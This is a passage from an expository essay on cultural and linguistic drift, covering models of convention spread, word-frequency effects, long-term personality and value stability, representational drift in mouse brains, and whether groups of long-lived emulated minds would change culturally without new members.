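The last row shows replacement alone, where each child copies one member of the older generation completely. Encounters cause faster fixation than this only if each one replaces more than about 0.15 per cent of a person's experience, whatever the size of the group. Below that level, people still overwrite their memories far more often than one generation replaces another, but they average over so many small samples that chance has little effect. Frequent contact therefore doesn't guarantee fast drift. If people talk ten times as much but each conversation affects them a tenth as much, their memories last just as long and fixation takes ten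 times as long.

To see how the group's size cancels out, suppose that successful innovations arise once in a thousand years, close to the typical pace of change in articles such as "the". With a 2-day memory lifetime, that rate requires about one error in 180,000 encounters. The village then produces about 20 innovations a year, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of succeeding. The crew produces about six every ten years, each with a 1 in 600 chance. Both therefore start a successful innovation about once in a thousand years, although successful innovations spread much faster through the crew.

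The number of people can be a poor guide to the speed of drift if some have much more influence than others. Geneticists use the effective population size, which is the size of a Wright-Fisher population that would drift at the same rate. Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty, in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, apply this idea to culture. For a group of constant size N, they calculate the effective size by dividing N − 1 by the variance in how many people copy each member. This variance is about 1 if everybody is equally likely to be copied. If it is 10 in the village, because people mostly copy a few prominent residents, the effective size is about 20 and fixation takes about 11 years instead of 110. Deffner and colleagues also found that networks with a few highly connected people tend to lower the effective size, while small-world networks, made up of tight clusters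 with occasional links between them, tend to raise it.

A memory lifetime of 2 days may seem far too short. Baxter and colleagues note that people who move to a new region after many years elsewhere may keep parts of their old dialect, which would be impossible if new neighbours overwrote their habits within a week. Blythe and Croft acknowledge that lifetimes of days or less look unreasonable, but argue that a short memory lifetime does not make people noticeably changeable. A speaker whose neighbours all use the convention keeps replacing old examples of it with new ones, so they sound the same for decades. This explains why speech stays the same in a stable community better than it explains why people who move keep parts of their old dialect. For well-practised habits such as an accent, the appropriate ε is probably much smaller than 0.01.

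### Generational replacement as a special case

The last row of the table applies the same equation to a child who adopts one adult's usage completely, so ε = 1. This happens once per generation in each position in the group, so R is once per 25 years. The memory lifetime is then 25 years, the fixation time is of order 25N years, and successful innovations arise at a rate of η per 25 years. About one child in 40 would have to learn the new form from an adult who uses the old one for there to be one successful innovation per thousand years.

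In the model, therefore, a death followed by a birth replaces stored experience, and so does a conversation. The turnover of stored experience, whatever its cause, sets the rate at which new conventions arise. The size of each replacement affects how strongly chance acts while a convention spreads. Children who blend the speech of several adults have an ε below 1, which makes generational drift slower than the table suggests.

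This result doesn't depend much on the details. Blythe and Croft show that adding births, deaths and changing networks to the model leads to the same equation with different values. *Neutral evolution* adds that if speakers keep varying numbers of utterances in memory, or store them differently at different ages, usually only the time scale changes.

The replacement view and the interaction view then differ over the values of R and ε, and both can be right about different practices. The panel surveys suggest that on most questions less than 1 per cent of American adults make a lasting change in two years. If the rate were exactly 1 per cent, opinion were evenly divided, and people changed only by copying somebody at random, half of the copying would leave opinions unchanged. About 2 per cent of people would therefore copy somebody every two years, or 1 per cent a year, which implies a memory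 lifetime of about a century. Generational replacement is faster, so it should dominate, as it does for many attitudes. For a turn of phrase or a way of greeting, the memory lifetime is probably much shorter than a generation, so encounters should dominate. When Blythe and Croft tested the model against the history of grammatical articles in 52 languages, it fitted better if people could change throughout life than if they changed only in childhood.

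### When one variant has an advantage

So far neither variant has had an advantage. Blythe and Croft represent selection with a number s, which sets how much more likely people who use the innovation are to serve as models. If s is 0.1, somebody who always uses the innovation is 10 per cent more likely to serve as a model than somebody who never does.

Strong selection reverses the role of group size. The fixation time now depends on the logarithm of N/ε, so it rises only slightly in larger groups. With the crew's and village's values of R and ε and an s of 0.1, a successful innovation takes about seven months to spread through the crew and about a year to spread through the village. Without selection, the corresponding means are 6.6 and 220 years. The chance of success is about 18 per cent in both groups, however, so the number of successful innovations no longer stays the same as the group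 grows. It rises in proportion to N, because a larger group produces more innovations and each is just as likely to win. (A tendency to conform to the majority would work differently, making it harder for an innovation to establish itself as the group grows.)

Selection starts to matter when s exceeds about ε/(2N), which is roughly 0.0008 for the crew and 0.000025 for the village. A preference far too weak for anyone to notice could therefore outweigh chance. This limits how well the interaction view can explain drift in the strict sense. The same small steps that let people adjust throughout life also average out the accidents that cause drift, and much of the change that encounters produce may therefore have a direction.

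Chance and selection can also contribute to the same change at different times. Ahern, Newberry and colleagues studied how English acquired the auxiliary "do", as "You asked not" became "You did not ask" (*Evolutionary forces in language change*, 2016). They found evidence of selection in negative statements and commands, but could not rule out drift in questions, where "do" had first become common. They suggest that chance may have made "do" common in questions, and speakers then extended it to other sentences for consistency or ease.

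### Biology's dispute about the molecular clock

Biologists have also argued about whether to count change by the generation or by the year. In the 1960s they noticed that proteins in different lineages seemed to change at a fairly steady rate, which they called the molecular clock. The geneticist Motoo Kimura explained this with the same cancellation that produces Rεη. A larger population has more new mutations, but each neutral mutation is less likely to spread to everyone, so the long-run rate of change equals the mutation rate.

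This left open whether the mutation rate is constant per generation or per year. Mice go through dozens of generations in the time humans take for one. If each generation added the same number of mutations, mouse DNA should change dozens of times faster per year. Proteins instead seemed to change at a roughly constant rate per year. In later DNA comparisons, rodent lineages did change faster per year than primate lineages, but by much less than the difference in generation length would imply.

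Part of the explanation is that the cells that produce sperm keep dividing and accumulating damage throughout a man's life, so each additional year of a father's age adds one or two new mutations to a child. Selection may also contribute. Tomoko Ohta, another geneticist, argued that many mutations are slightly harmful, and that short-lived species tend to have large populations, in which selection removes such mutations more effectively. This would partly offset the effect of their shorter generations.

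Kimura's formula could not settle the dispute, because the answer depended on which physical process causes the errors and how often it happens. The same is true of Rεη. If innovations come mainly from children who infer a different grammar, they arise once per childhood. If they come from slips and reinterpretations in ordinary conversation, they arise per encounter. The comparison fails for how innovations spread, because a new mutation has to wait for births, while a new word can reach everybody in a village within the lifetime of the person who coined it.

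### Why common words change slowly

The most common words tend to be replaced most slowly, which is an objection to the interaction view, because if each use of a word is an opportunity for it to change, common words should change fastest. *Across the Curious Parallel of Language and Species Evolution* describes a 2007 study of 200 common words in 87 Indo-European languages, in which the biologist Mark Pagel and colleagues found that frequency of use explained half of the variation in the rate of replacement. The words for "two" in all these languages descend from one ancestral word, whereas words for "bird" have changed more often, according to *Darwinian perspectives on the evolution of human languages*. *Usage frequency and lexical class determine the evolution of kinship terms* found the same pattern in ten words for relatives. *Semantic Factors Predict the Rate of Lexical Replacement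 of Content Words* found that a word's number of synonyms, its number of senses and how easily people can picture what it refers to also help to predict replacement.

One explanation is selection. Because people need common words constantly, the pressure to keep them intelligible and efficient may be stronger, which would work against any new form. The other explanation is drift. A speaker who hears a verb's past tense twice a month may, by chance, hear only "spilled" for a while, whereas hearing a verb fifty times a day gives a sample much closer to the community's actual mixture. Reali and Griffiths showed in *Words as alleles* (2010) that a model without selection can reproduce the link between a word's frequency and its risk of extinction.

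Whether the drift explanation works in Blythe and Croft's model depends on how people forget. Suppose a crew of six uses one expression 50 times a day and another 5 times a day. If new examples displace old ones and memory always holds about 100 examples of each, ε is 0.01 for both. The common expression then reaches fixation in 3.3 years and the rare one in 33, and the objection is that we do not find this pattern. But if memories fade after about 2 days however much people talk, memory holds about 100 examples of the common expression and only 10 of the rare one. The rare expression then has an ε of 0.1 and reaches fixation in four months, ten times faster than the common one. The evidence from word frequency therefore counts against a memory of fixed size, not against the interaction view in general. The time scale of forgetting also matters for emulated minds, since speeding up their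 conversation might or might not speed up their forgetting.

Ahern and colleagues examined 36 verbs with competing past-tense forms in American texts from 1810 to 2009. They could rule out drift for six verbs, and in four of these the irregular form was gaining ground, as when "snuck" displaced "sneaked". Among the 20 verbs whose history was most consistent with drift, the estimated effective population size rose with the verb's frequency (a correlation of 0.66), so chance fluctuations were weaker for common verbs, a pattern that fits fading memories. However, Ventura, Plotkin and Roberts (2022) point out in *Drift as a Driver of Language Change* that the results of such tests can change depending on whether researchers divide the texts into periods of equal length or into batches with equal amounts of data.

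To test the two explanations, Ventura and colleagues taught 400 people two invented nouns, "buko" for book and "hudo" for hand, with two possible plural endings, "-fip" and "-tay". One noun appeared in the plural 6 times and the other 18 times. For half the participants, the two endings were equally common with each noun. For the rest, one ending was five times as common as the other, which gave them a reason to prefer it. They then asked everyone to produce plurals and counted how often people used a single ending throughout.

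| Endings in training | Used one ending for the rare noun | Used one ending for the common noun |
|---|---|---|
| Equally common | 42 per cent | 32 per cent |
| One five times as common | 71 per cent | 52 per cent |

In both conditions, people settled on one ending more often for the rare noun than for the common one. They preferred the more frequent ending about equally strongly for both nouns. Ventura and colleagues conclude that drift is enough to explain why rare words become regular sooner.

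The experiment counts against the idea that selection must be stronger on common words, but the evidence for drift is weaker than the conclusion suggests. When the two endings were equally common, the researchers estimated that most participants simply chose at random each time. Someone who chooses at random six times has only about a 3 per cent chance of using the same ending every time, so sampling accidents of this kind explain about 2 of the 10 percentage points between the two nouns. Most of the difference came from people who used one ending regardless of their training. They made up an estimated 37 per cent of participants for the rare noun and 31 per cent for the common one, and may have been simplifying the task. The participants also learned alone, so the experiment did not test what happens when people keep adjusting to one another.

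A further limit of the drift explanation is that it accounts more easily for the contest between "spilt" and "spilled" than for the long survival of "two". In Blythe and Croft's model, the rate at which successful innovations arise depends on the memory lifetime and the innovation rate. If both are the same for common and rare words, chance will settle an existing competition sooner for the rare word, but in the long run new forms will replace old ones equally often for both. For "two" to survive for thousands of years, common words must attract fewer errors, selection must work against new forms, or the community must be so large that a new form of a common word needs longer than recorded history to take over.

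Some kinds of change do affect common words first. Kapatsinski (2023), in *Lexical frequency and diffusion*, reviews evidence that speakers shorten and simplify the words they use most. Many English speakers drop the middle vowel of "every", weaken it in "memory", and keep it in the rarer "mammary". Changes by analogy, such as replacing an irregular past tense with a regular one, usually start with rare words, because speakers have had less practice with the exceptional form and remember it less firmly.

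Kapatsinski also describes more direct evidence that individual uses leave lasting traces. Speakers tend to drop a final "t" before a consonant, and words that often appear in that position also lose the "t" more often before vowels. The French word "pas" once meant only "step" but came to mean "not" because people so often used it in "ne pas". In these cases, the number of uses in contexts that favor the change predicts it better than total frequency does, as the interaction view implies if people learn different things from different encounters.

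Other experiments that Kapatsinski cites found that speakers have more difficulty imitating another person's pronunciation of common words. In the model's terms, ε is smaller for more practiced habits. The calculations for the crew and the village assume that ε stays constant. If it falls with experience, the same conversation will change a person less in their hundredth year than in their twentieth, and counting encounters will overstate how much a long-lived group changes.

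## The experience view: minds change with the time they live through

People also change when nobody is talking to them. Someone who spends a winter alone may go back over an old quarrel many times and end up with a different opinion of the other person. On the experience view, changes like this are the main source of cultural change. A group's culture drifts because its members change, even if nobody new arrives and the members say little to one another.

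On this view, new variants arise not just from copying errors and the changed conditions in which newcomers grow up, but also from people who change between encounters and bring those changes to the next one.

### Three meanings of subjective time

"The time a mind has lived through" could mean how long the time felt, how much new experience it contained, or how much the brain aged. A person goes through all three in an ordinary year, but an emulated mind could have one without the others.

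Felt duration is how long a period seems to the person living through it. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, an essay about how to measure wellbeing, compares two accounts of it. One account ties felt duration to the speed of thought relative to outside events, and the other to the number of separate moments, or "frames", of experience in each second. The essay defends the first account by imagining a simulated brain that somebody slows down while you are talking to it. If its felt time did not slow down as well, the simulated person would experience the conversation before it took place, which is absurd. By the same reasoning, an emulated mind running 1,000 times faster would feel a thousand years go by in one calendar year, if it is conscious at all.

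However, felt duration is probably a poor measure of cultural change. *Welfare and felt duration* (Mogensen, 2023) argues that no known account of subjective duration makes it plausible that how long an experience feels determines how good or bad it is for someone. A similar doubt applies to changes of outlook, since a dull afternoon that seems endless is unlikely to change a person more than an absorbing one that seems short.

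The amount of new experience is a better candidate, but speeding up a mind does not guarantee more of it. An emulated mind in a large, well-populated virtual town might have a thousand years' worth of new experience. One in a single virtual room with a shelf of books would run out of new material within a few subjective decades, although it could keep thinking about what it had read.

Biological ageing means the wear and slow chemical change of brain tissue. A scan records the brain at one moment, so an emulated mind would age in this sense only if its builders modelled those slow changes. They would have good reason to leave out any that lead to dementia, but they could not leave out every slow process, because learning depends on lasting changes in the connections between neurons. A mind scanned at 35 might therefore keep the brain of a 35-year-old while it accumulated centuries of memories.

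### How far people move from their earlier selves

Psychologists usually measure lasting change in personality by testing the same people twice and correlating the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means everybody has kept their position relative to the others, and a correlation of 0 means the first scores don't help predict the second. The correlation falls below 1 even over a short interval, because questionnaires are imprecise. Like Kiley and Vaisey's test, it also doesn't detect any change that everybody shares.

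The longest interval, 63 years, comes from a Scottish study. In about 1950, teachers rated a sample of 14-year-olds on six characteristics, including self-confidence, perseverance and stability of moods. Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016), in *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, traced the survivors. The 174 who took part rated themselves on the same characteristics, and each asked someone who knew them well to rate them too. None of the six showed a significant positive correlation with the teachers' ratings. A more complex model that allowed for differences between the kinds of rater estimated stability at 0.26 for stability of moods and 0.22 for conscientiousness, though the second estimate was just short of statistical significance. It found no clear evidence of stability for the other four.

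These results probably exaggerate how much people change. *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) points out that different people gave the ratings at the two ages and that each characteristic had only one question. Even at 77, the participants and people who knew them well agreed only moderately (correlations of 0.26 to 0.48), so the ratings could not have matched closely across 63 years even if nobody had changed.

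Damian and colleagues avoided the first problem by using self-descriptions that 1,795 Americans gave in high school and again 50 years later. The average correlation between the two was 0.23, or 0.31 after correcting for measurement error. Some of a teenager's personality therefore lasts half a century, but even the corrected figure means that differences between people at 16 account for only about a tenth of the differences at 66. Depending on the trait, 20 to 60 per cent of participants had changed by more than measurement error could explain.

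Adults change less than teenagers, so if emulated minds are scans of adults, studies that begin in adulthood are the better guide. Harris and colleagues cite a study of 99 men who took a personality test in middle age and again thirty years later, at an average age of 77. Correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.74 across the test's 13 scales.

Values matter more than personality for cultural drift, but fewer long studies have measured them. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years and asked how important they found values such as security, power and helping others. The correlation between their answers averaged 0.53 for surveys one to three years apart and 0.44 over the full 12 years. Imprecise measurement and passing moods probably explain most of the gap between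 0.53 and 1, since answers one year apart correlated only slightly more than answers three years apart. The fall from 0.53 to 0.44, about a sixth, reflects real change in values over the additional decade.

Whether such falls continue at the same rate matters for minds that live for centuries. Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021) reanalyses some early retests and estimates a correlation of 0.96 over one year, which implies about 0.65 over ten years and slightly above 0.1 over 50. Damian and colleagues found a higher correlation than that after 50 years, even though their participants began as teenagers, so the decline seems to slow as the interval grows. Fraley and Roberts (2005) had predicted this. In their model, constant influences such as a person's genes stop the correlation from falling much below 0.20, even when people are first tested in adolescence. They had no data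 for intervals longer than 30 years, but the uncorrected figure of 0.23 after 50 years is close to their prediction.

It is less clear that an emulated mind would have the same floor. People keep their genes for life and tend to seek out roles and surroundings that suit them. Genes would keep influencing an emulated mind only if the software modelled how they regulate the brain, and the mind's surroundings would depend partly on whoever ran the hardware.

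### Age and plasticity

The experience view allows some years to change a person more than others. Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, combined 152 studies and adjusted their results to a common interval of 6.7 years. The correlation between people's earlier and later personality scores rose from 0.31 in childhood to 0.54 in the college years and 0.64 at age 30, then levelled off at about 0.74 between 50 and 70. This suggests that personality keeps becoming more stable until about 50.

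Newer evidence suggests that personality stability levels off earlier. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a meta-analysis of studies published since 2005 with 178,503 participants, found little evidence that stability increases after age 25. *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five* (Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues, 2022) used two national panels and found that stability peaks in midlife and declines in old age. None of these studies found an age at which people stop changing.

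Values follow a similar pattern. In the Dutch study, the correlation between people's values 12 years apart was 0.34 for the youngest generation, 0.47 for the baby boomers and 0.40 for the oldest. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) analysed two German panels that lasted 18 and 26 years, and found that people's values kept changing up to about age 40, though more slowly than in childhood and adolescence.

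Whether emulated minds would also change less over time depends on why people do. If the cause is the maturing and ageing of brain tissue, a mind scanned at 30 could stay as changeable as a 30-year-old indefinitely. If the cause is accumulated experience, with each new event adding proportionally less to what the mind has learned, the mind would become more settled however young its simulated tissue remained. A third possible cause is that people settle into long-term jobs and relationships, which an emulated mind might not do. These changes happen at roughly the same ages, so the studies cannot separate their effects. The decline in stability in old age is easier to interpret. Harris and colleagues suggest that changed circumstances and declining physical and mental abilities may alter personality late in life, and an emulated mind could avoid the decline in abilities.

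### Neurons that change what they respond to

The brain's response to a situation can change even when the situation does not. Some neurons in a mouse's hippocampus, a region essential for remembering events, become active when the animal is at a particular spot, and together they form a kind of map. In 2013, Ziv and colleagues showed that maps of the same place differ dramatically when recorded days or weeks apart, as Lee and Brandon (2023) recount in *Time and experience are independent determinants of representational drift in CA1*. Neuroscientists had previously believed that the map of a familiar place stayed the same for weeks or months. Researchers call this representational drift, a gradual change in the set of neurons that respond to an unchanged situation, and they have since found it in many other parts of the brain.

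Two experiments published in 2023 tested whether elapsed time or experience causes representational drift. In *Time and experience differentially affect distinct aspects of hippocampal representational drift*, Geva, Deitch and colleagues (2023) recorded large populations of neurons over several weeks while mice explored two familiar environments. The mice visited one environment every two days and the other every four (Geva 2022, *Differential effects of time and experience on hippocampal representational drift*). In eight days they made about four visits to one and two to the other, so the researchers could compare different amounts of experience over the same period.

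Time and experience had different effects. A neuron's activity level changed with elapsed time, and this change carried over from one environment to the other. The location it responded to changed with the number of visits, and this change was specific to the environment. In the second experiment, Khatib and colleagues looked at changes within a single day. Lee and Brandon report that the amount of active exploration strongly predicted the drift, regardless of elapsed time.

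In these experiments, "elapsed time" includes the eating, sleeping and moving around that the mice did in their cages between visits. The experiments therefore separate experience of one place from everything else a brain does, but not lived time from time on an outside clock. In an emulated mind, both kinds of drift would speed up with the simulation if the software included the processes behind them. Lee and Brandon suggest that time-driven drift may come from the turnover of molecules in the cells, which the builders of an emulation might leave out.

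Later studies make it harder to treat the total amount of experience as the clock:

- *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules* compared mice that performed a task every day for a week with mice that took a week's break. Activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, changed equally in both cases, so repeating the task added nothing measurable.
- *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments* (2025) used virtual reality to keep the mice's surroundings and behaviour almost constant. The maps still drifted, so drift does not require anything new to happen.
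- Elyasaf, Rubin and Ziv, in *Novel off-context experience constrains hippocampal representational drift*, found that new experiences elsewhere limited the drift in the map of a familiar place.
- GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2025), in *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, greatly reduced drift by inhibiting neurons that influence the recorded area. They also found that drift occurs mostly around the transitions between episodes, which suggests that a day of many short episodes could produce more of it than a day of one long one.

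All of this bears only indirectly on values. Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, recorded more than 110,000 neurons in six mice that ran through a maze over 47 days. The correlation between the patterns of activity at the same spot fell from 0.47 in neighbouring sessions to 0.12 in the sessions furthest apart, with no sign that it would level off above zero. But the relationships between the patterns lasted, so spots with similar patterns at the start still had similar patterns at the end, much as the distances on a map stay the same when you rotate it. *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift* likewise found that, after weeks of drift, researchers could still tell from the neurons which environment a mouse was in.

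A brain can therefore replace much of its code for a maze while the animal still runs the maze as before. A person's belief that promises are binding might survive a similar change in the neurons that encode it. Lee and Brandon describe the effect of drift on cognition as unexplored, and there is even less evidence from humans. *A Passage of Time Signal in the Human Brain* (van Wassenhove, Kanter and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study that scanned two resting people on 30 consecutive days and found that their brain connectivity patterns were less alike the further apart the days were. Representational drift shows that a brain keeps changing even when life is repetitive, but it is not evidence that people's values change with lived time, for which the experience view has to rely on the surveys.

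### From individual change to group change

Individual changes in opposite directions cancel out in a group's average. If N members each shift by a random amount of typical size d, and their shifts are independent, the group's average shifts by about d/√N. For a hundred emulated minds, that is a tenth of the typical individual shift. The members would become more different from one another, but the averages of two such groups would hardly diverge.

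This cancelling depends on independence. If r is the correlation between any two members' shifts, the typical shift in the average is

d × √(r + (1 − r)/N)

With r at only 0.1, the average of a hundred minds moves by about a third of d, instead of the tenth it would move if the shifts were independent. Adding more minds makes almost no difference, since the average of 10,000 would still move by about a third of d, instead of a hundredth.

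People change in many of the same ways over their lives. Damian and colleagues found that the average level of a trait shifted by half a standard deviation over 50 years, mostly towards greater maturity. In the German panels, people came to place more value on helping others and on social order, and less on success and power. Changes like these do not cancel out, however large the group. But they have a direction, so they are not drift in the strict sense, and two separate groups would change in the same way rather than diverge.

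For two groups to diverge, the members of each need to change together in a way that the other group does not. One possible cause is an event that only one group lives through, such as a bitter dispute over who controls the hardware. Another is social reinforcement, as when a member who has lost interest in tradition persuades some of the others. Their shifts are then correlated, but the group is changing through encounters, as the interaction view says. A hundred minds that each spent a thousand years alone might all end up very different from how they began without moving in any shared direction. The experience view therefore explains where new ideas come from better than it explains why a whole group adopts them.

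### Beyond the human lifespan

No human has lived for more than about 120 years, and the longest of these personality studies covers 63. Any claim about a thousand subjective years is an extrapolation, whether the claim is that minds would keep changing or that they would grow less flexible, as Robin Hanson expects of emulated minds.

How far a person drifts over a very long life depends heavily on how experience is assumed to change them. If each year moves a person by a random step of the same typical size, they will typically move about seven times as far between the ages of 30 and 1,000 as between 10 and 30. If their outlook is instead the average of everything they have lived through, with each year counting equally, each new year matters less than the last, and they will move only about 70 per cent as far in the later period as in the earlier one.

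The human evidence does not fit either assumption well. Stability rises steeply between childhood and young adulthood, as it should if experience accumulates. But under pure averaging it should keep rising throughout life, and the newer meta-analysis found little increase after 25. Extrapolation has also been unreliable over much shorter periods. Damian and colleagues report that an earlier meta-analysis, based mostly on studies of ten years or less, predicted that conscientiousness and emotional stability would each shift by about one standard deviation between 20 and 70. Damian and colleagues measured an average shift across all traits of half that size.

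How fast a mind kept changing would depend largely on how much it forgot. Each new year would influence it less than the last if it kept all its memories, but it could go on changing as fast as before if it lost the oldest ones.

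## Can a culture change without new members?

In a group that nobody joins or leaves, culture should hardly change according to the replacement view but keep changing according to the other two. Nobody has observed such a group for several generations, so the evidence is indirect. Historical linguists can check whether languages have changed at the pace expected if children caused all the change. Experimenters can keep the same few people together for an afternoon and compare them with groups that receive newcomers.

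### Article histories in 52 languages

Blythe and Croft used 84 sources to trace the history of articles in their 52 languages, and divided each history into four stages. A language begins with no article, then uses "that" for "the" or "one" for "a", then develops a separate word for the article, and finally attaches the article to the noun. Eventually speakers drop it and the cycle starts again. Bulgarian's definite article went through all four stages between 800 and 2000, whereas Russian developed no article in that time. Once begun, a change took roughly 100 years to spread through the community.

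Blythe and Croft then calculated each model's likelihood, which is the probability of these histories under that model's assumptions about speakers. A model with more adjustable numbers can usually reach a higher likelihood, so the researchers compared models using the Akaike information criterion, a score that penalises each additional number. The gap between two models' scores converts into a ratio of support. They dismissed a model as too implausible once it had about 150 times less support than its rival.

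The baseline model contains no individual speakers. Every language at a given stage has the same constant yearly chance of moving to the next, however many people speak it, and each change spreads instantly. The model has only one adjustable number, and it fitted the indefinite article well but the definite article less well, probably because several languages changed their definite articles unusually fast.

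In the child-driven model, each child learns from one adult, sometimes infers a newer form than the adult uses, and keeps the result for life. A generation lasts 25 years. Blythe and Croft estimated the average size of each speech community and used whichever values of the children's error rate and the new form's advantage fitted best.

Even the best fits were very poor. The child-driven model had about 10⁴⁴ times less support than the baseline for the definite article and about 10¹³ times less for the indefinite. Blythe and Croft acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair, because perhaps no model of individual speakers could reproduce the baseline. So they also measured how far the histories departed from the model's predictions, on a scale where a good fit scores about 1. The child-driven model scored 31,300 for the definite article and 226 for the indefinite.

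A ratio like 10⁴⁴ arises because some of the recorded histories are practically impossible under the model. A mistake in one of the model's other assumptions could also make them look impossible, so the ratio is not a realistic estimate of the odds against a theory, and the reason for the poor fit is more informative.

### Why the child-driven model fits so badly

The reason is population size. The communities in the sample differ in size by a factor of about a million. If a new form has no advantage, the time it takes to spread is proportional to the number of speakers, as with any habit that spreads by chance. At one round of copying every 25 years, it would take about 2.5 million years to spread through a community of 100,000.

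A strong advantage solves that problem by making new forms spread quickly, but it also makes the number that succeed rise with the number of speakers. A language with ten million speakers should then change its articles about a thousand times as often as one with ten thousand. The histories show nothing close to that difference, and the baseline, which ignores population size, fits them far better. Letting children mix several adults' grammars makes the child-driven model fit even worse, because blending slows the spread further.

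Lifelong change helps because speakers have many more opportunities to adjust. But in a community where everyone has a similar number of contacts, it beats the best child-driven model only if the memory lifetime is less than an hour, and comes close to the baseline only if it is about a minute. That is hard to believe, because people can keep traces of a childhood dialect for decades.

The fit improves much more if some speakers have far more contacts than others. Blythe and Croft took estimates of this inequality from studies of networks such as phone calls, film collaborations and social media. At a typical level of inequality, the effective size of a community grows only with the cube root of its actual size, so a community a million times larger behaves as if it were a hundred times larger. Lifelong change then fits the histories over a wide range of memory lifetimes, though these must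 still be much shorter than a human life. The best-fitting versions give new forms only a slight advantage.

Unequal networks also improve the child-driven model, but only for the indefinite article and within a limited range of settings. Much of the improvement therefore comes from who influences whom rather than the age at which people change. Blythe and Croft also left out prestige and assumed that the influences on speakers stayed constant over time and space, so the weak effect of population size may have other explanations.

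The result may not apply to all grammar either, because articles are among the least stable grammatical features. Basic word order can last between 1,000 and 100,000 years, and Blythe and Croft find that child-driven change could be fast enough to explain how such stable features change if networks are sufficiently unequal. Replacement of speakers might therefore set the pace for the slowest parts of a language, while encounters between speakers set it for the rest.

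The test is evidence against the view that children are the only important source of change in articles. Its main limitation as evidence about closed groups is that none of the 52 communities was closed, so it does not show how their languages would have developed if no children had been born. It also cannot separate the interaction view from the experience view.

### The centuries when nobody spoke Hebrew

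Blythe and Croft had to decide whether to count the centuries when people did not speak Hebrew, one of the languages in their sample. Their record of Hebrew runs from 1200 BCE to 200 CE and then from 1900 to 2000. They assume that the language stopped changing during the 1,700 years in between, so they count 1,500 years of Hebrew history instead of 3,200.

The data only weakly support this assumption. Hebrew had an attached definite article and no indefinite article both before and after the gap. But even if change had never stopped, a definite article at that stage would have had about a one in six chance of surviving 1,700 years unchanged, at the rate that best fits the other languages.

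The assumption does rule out calendar time as the cause of change, though few linguists would defend that idea anyway. It doesn't show whether change comes from children learning a language or from adults conversing in it. During the gap, children did not acquire Hebrew as their first language and adults did not chat in it, so a pause fits both explanations. Each generation also learned from the same old Hebrew texts. Complete records of their early conversations could give emulated minds a similar fixed reference, if they consulted them.

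### New Zealand English

Large communities can change much faster than the article histories suggest. In the mid-19th century, immigrants from different parts of Britain and Ireland brought their regional accents to New Zealand. Within about 50 years, a community of 100,000 or more speakers had settled on a single dialect. The linguist Peter Trudgill argued that this happened through accommodation alone, the process by which people who talk to each other become slightly more alike. In his account, prestige and national identity played no part.

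In *Neutral evolution*, Baxter and colleagues tested the idea with a model of copying in which no variant has an advantage, so a pronunciation's chance of winning equals its starting share. Trudgill had estimated the starting shares for several features, and in two of them a minority pronunciation had won. That is about what chance would produce, since the possible outcomes less likely than the actual one had a combined probability of 74 per cent.

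The change, however, happened far faster than unbiased copying predicts. If both speakers in a conversation adjust equally, the time to reach agreement depends only on the size of the community and how quickly people forget. Experiments with infants suggest that forgetting takes more than two days. Even if a speaker's habits were completely overwritten every two days, 100,000 people would take roughly 550 years to agree. If each encounter replaced only 1 per cent of a speaker's experience, they would take about 55,000 years. *Neutral evolution* concludes that unbiased copying can probably be ruled out.

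Selection could easily explain the speed. Suppose the memory lifetime is two days, each encounter replaces 1 per cent of experience, and people who use a new pronunciation are just 1 per cent more likely to serve as models. The pronunciation would then spread from one speaker to all 100,000 in about 14 years.

It is less clear what people were selecting for. If certain sounds had an advantage of their own, their starting shares should not predict the winners so well. A preference for whatever most people say would explain both the speed of the change and why most majority variants won, but *Neutral evolution* reports that models with this bias generally fit the starting shares worse than plain copying does. Such tests cannot distinguish fine differences because they have only a few features to compare. Unequal influence is another possibility. A few widely imitated speakers would speed up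 random change as well as selection, but an account based on accommodation between equals leaves them out.

Children grew up in New Zealand during the two generations in which the dialect formed, and they may have done much of the levelling, so the case does not show that a closed group can change this quickly. It does show that fast agreement in a large group is poor evidence of drift in the strict sense. If 100,000 emulated minds came to speak alike within a subjective lifetime, selection or unequal influence would be a more likely cause than drift.

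### Evidence that adults change their speech

Studies of adults provide more direct evidence. Blythe and Croft cite a study of Montreal French in which both older and younger speakers took part in a change in progress. Kamath and colleagues concluded that changes in word meaning among adults are not primarily generational. A crew that wintered together in Antarctica began to develop a shared accent.

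According to research that Blythe and Croft review, the sound changes that small children produce differ from those in the historical record, whereas adults' spontaneous variation is of the same type. Children are also very good at learning the conventions around them, including the exceptions. By late adolescence, however, people lead the spread of new forms. A closed group of adults would therefore still produce new variants, but it would lack the age group that usually does most to spread them.

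It is uncertain how much of an adult's adjustment lasts. People tend to reuse a construction they have just heard, but the effect soon fades. Blythe and Croft suggest that these effects might become permanent when a change is already under way in the community, but leave this for future research.

### Closed pairs against chains of learners

In the laboratory, researchers can control who joins a group. Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues used this control in 2015 to test whether an invented language needs new learners to become structured. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) describes the task, in which participants had to name pictures of three shapes, each with four possible textures. They began with twelve random words, so nothing in a word showed which shape or texture it referred to.

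In the chains, two people learned the words and then played a game in which one sent a word and the other had to pick the right picture. The next pair learned the words that one of them had used at the end. In the closed condition, the same two people kept playing. The chains developed compositional languages, in which one part of each word stood for the shape and another for the texture. The closed pairs' languages hardly changed and remained lists of unrelated words.

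Kirby attributes the difference to two pressures, one from learning and one from communication. Learners favour simple languages because they cannot remember everything. In an earlier experiment, people passed an invented language along chains without using it to communicate, and its 27 words for 27 scenes shrank to as few as two in some chains. Communication prevents this because a partner has to know which picture is meant. A compositional language is easy to learn and still distinguishes the pictures. A pair that stays together has already learned its twelve words, so it has no reason to reorganise them.

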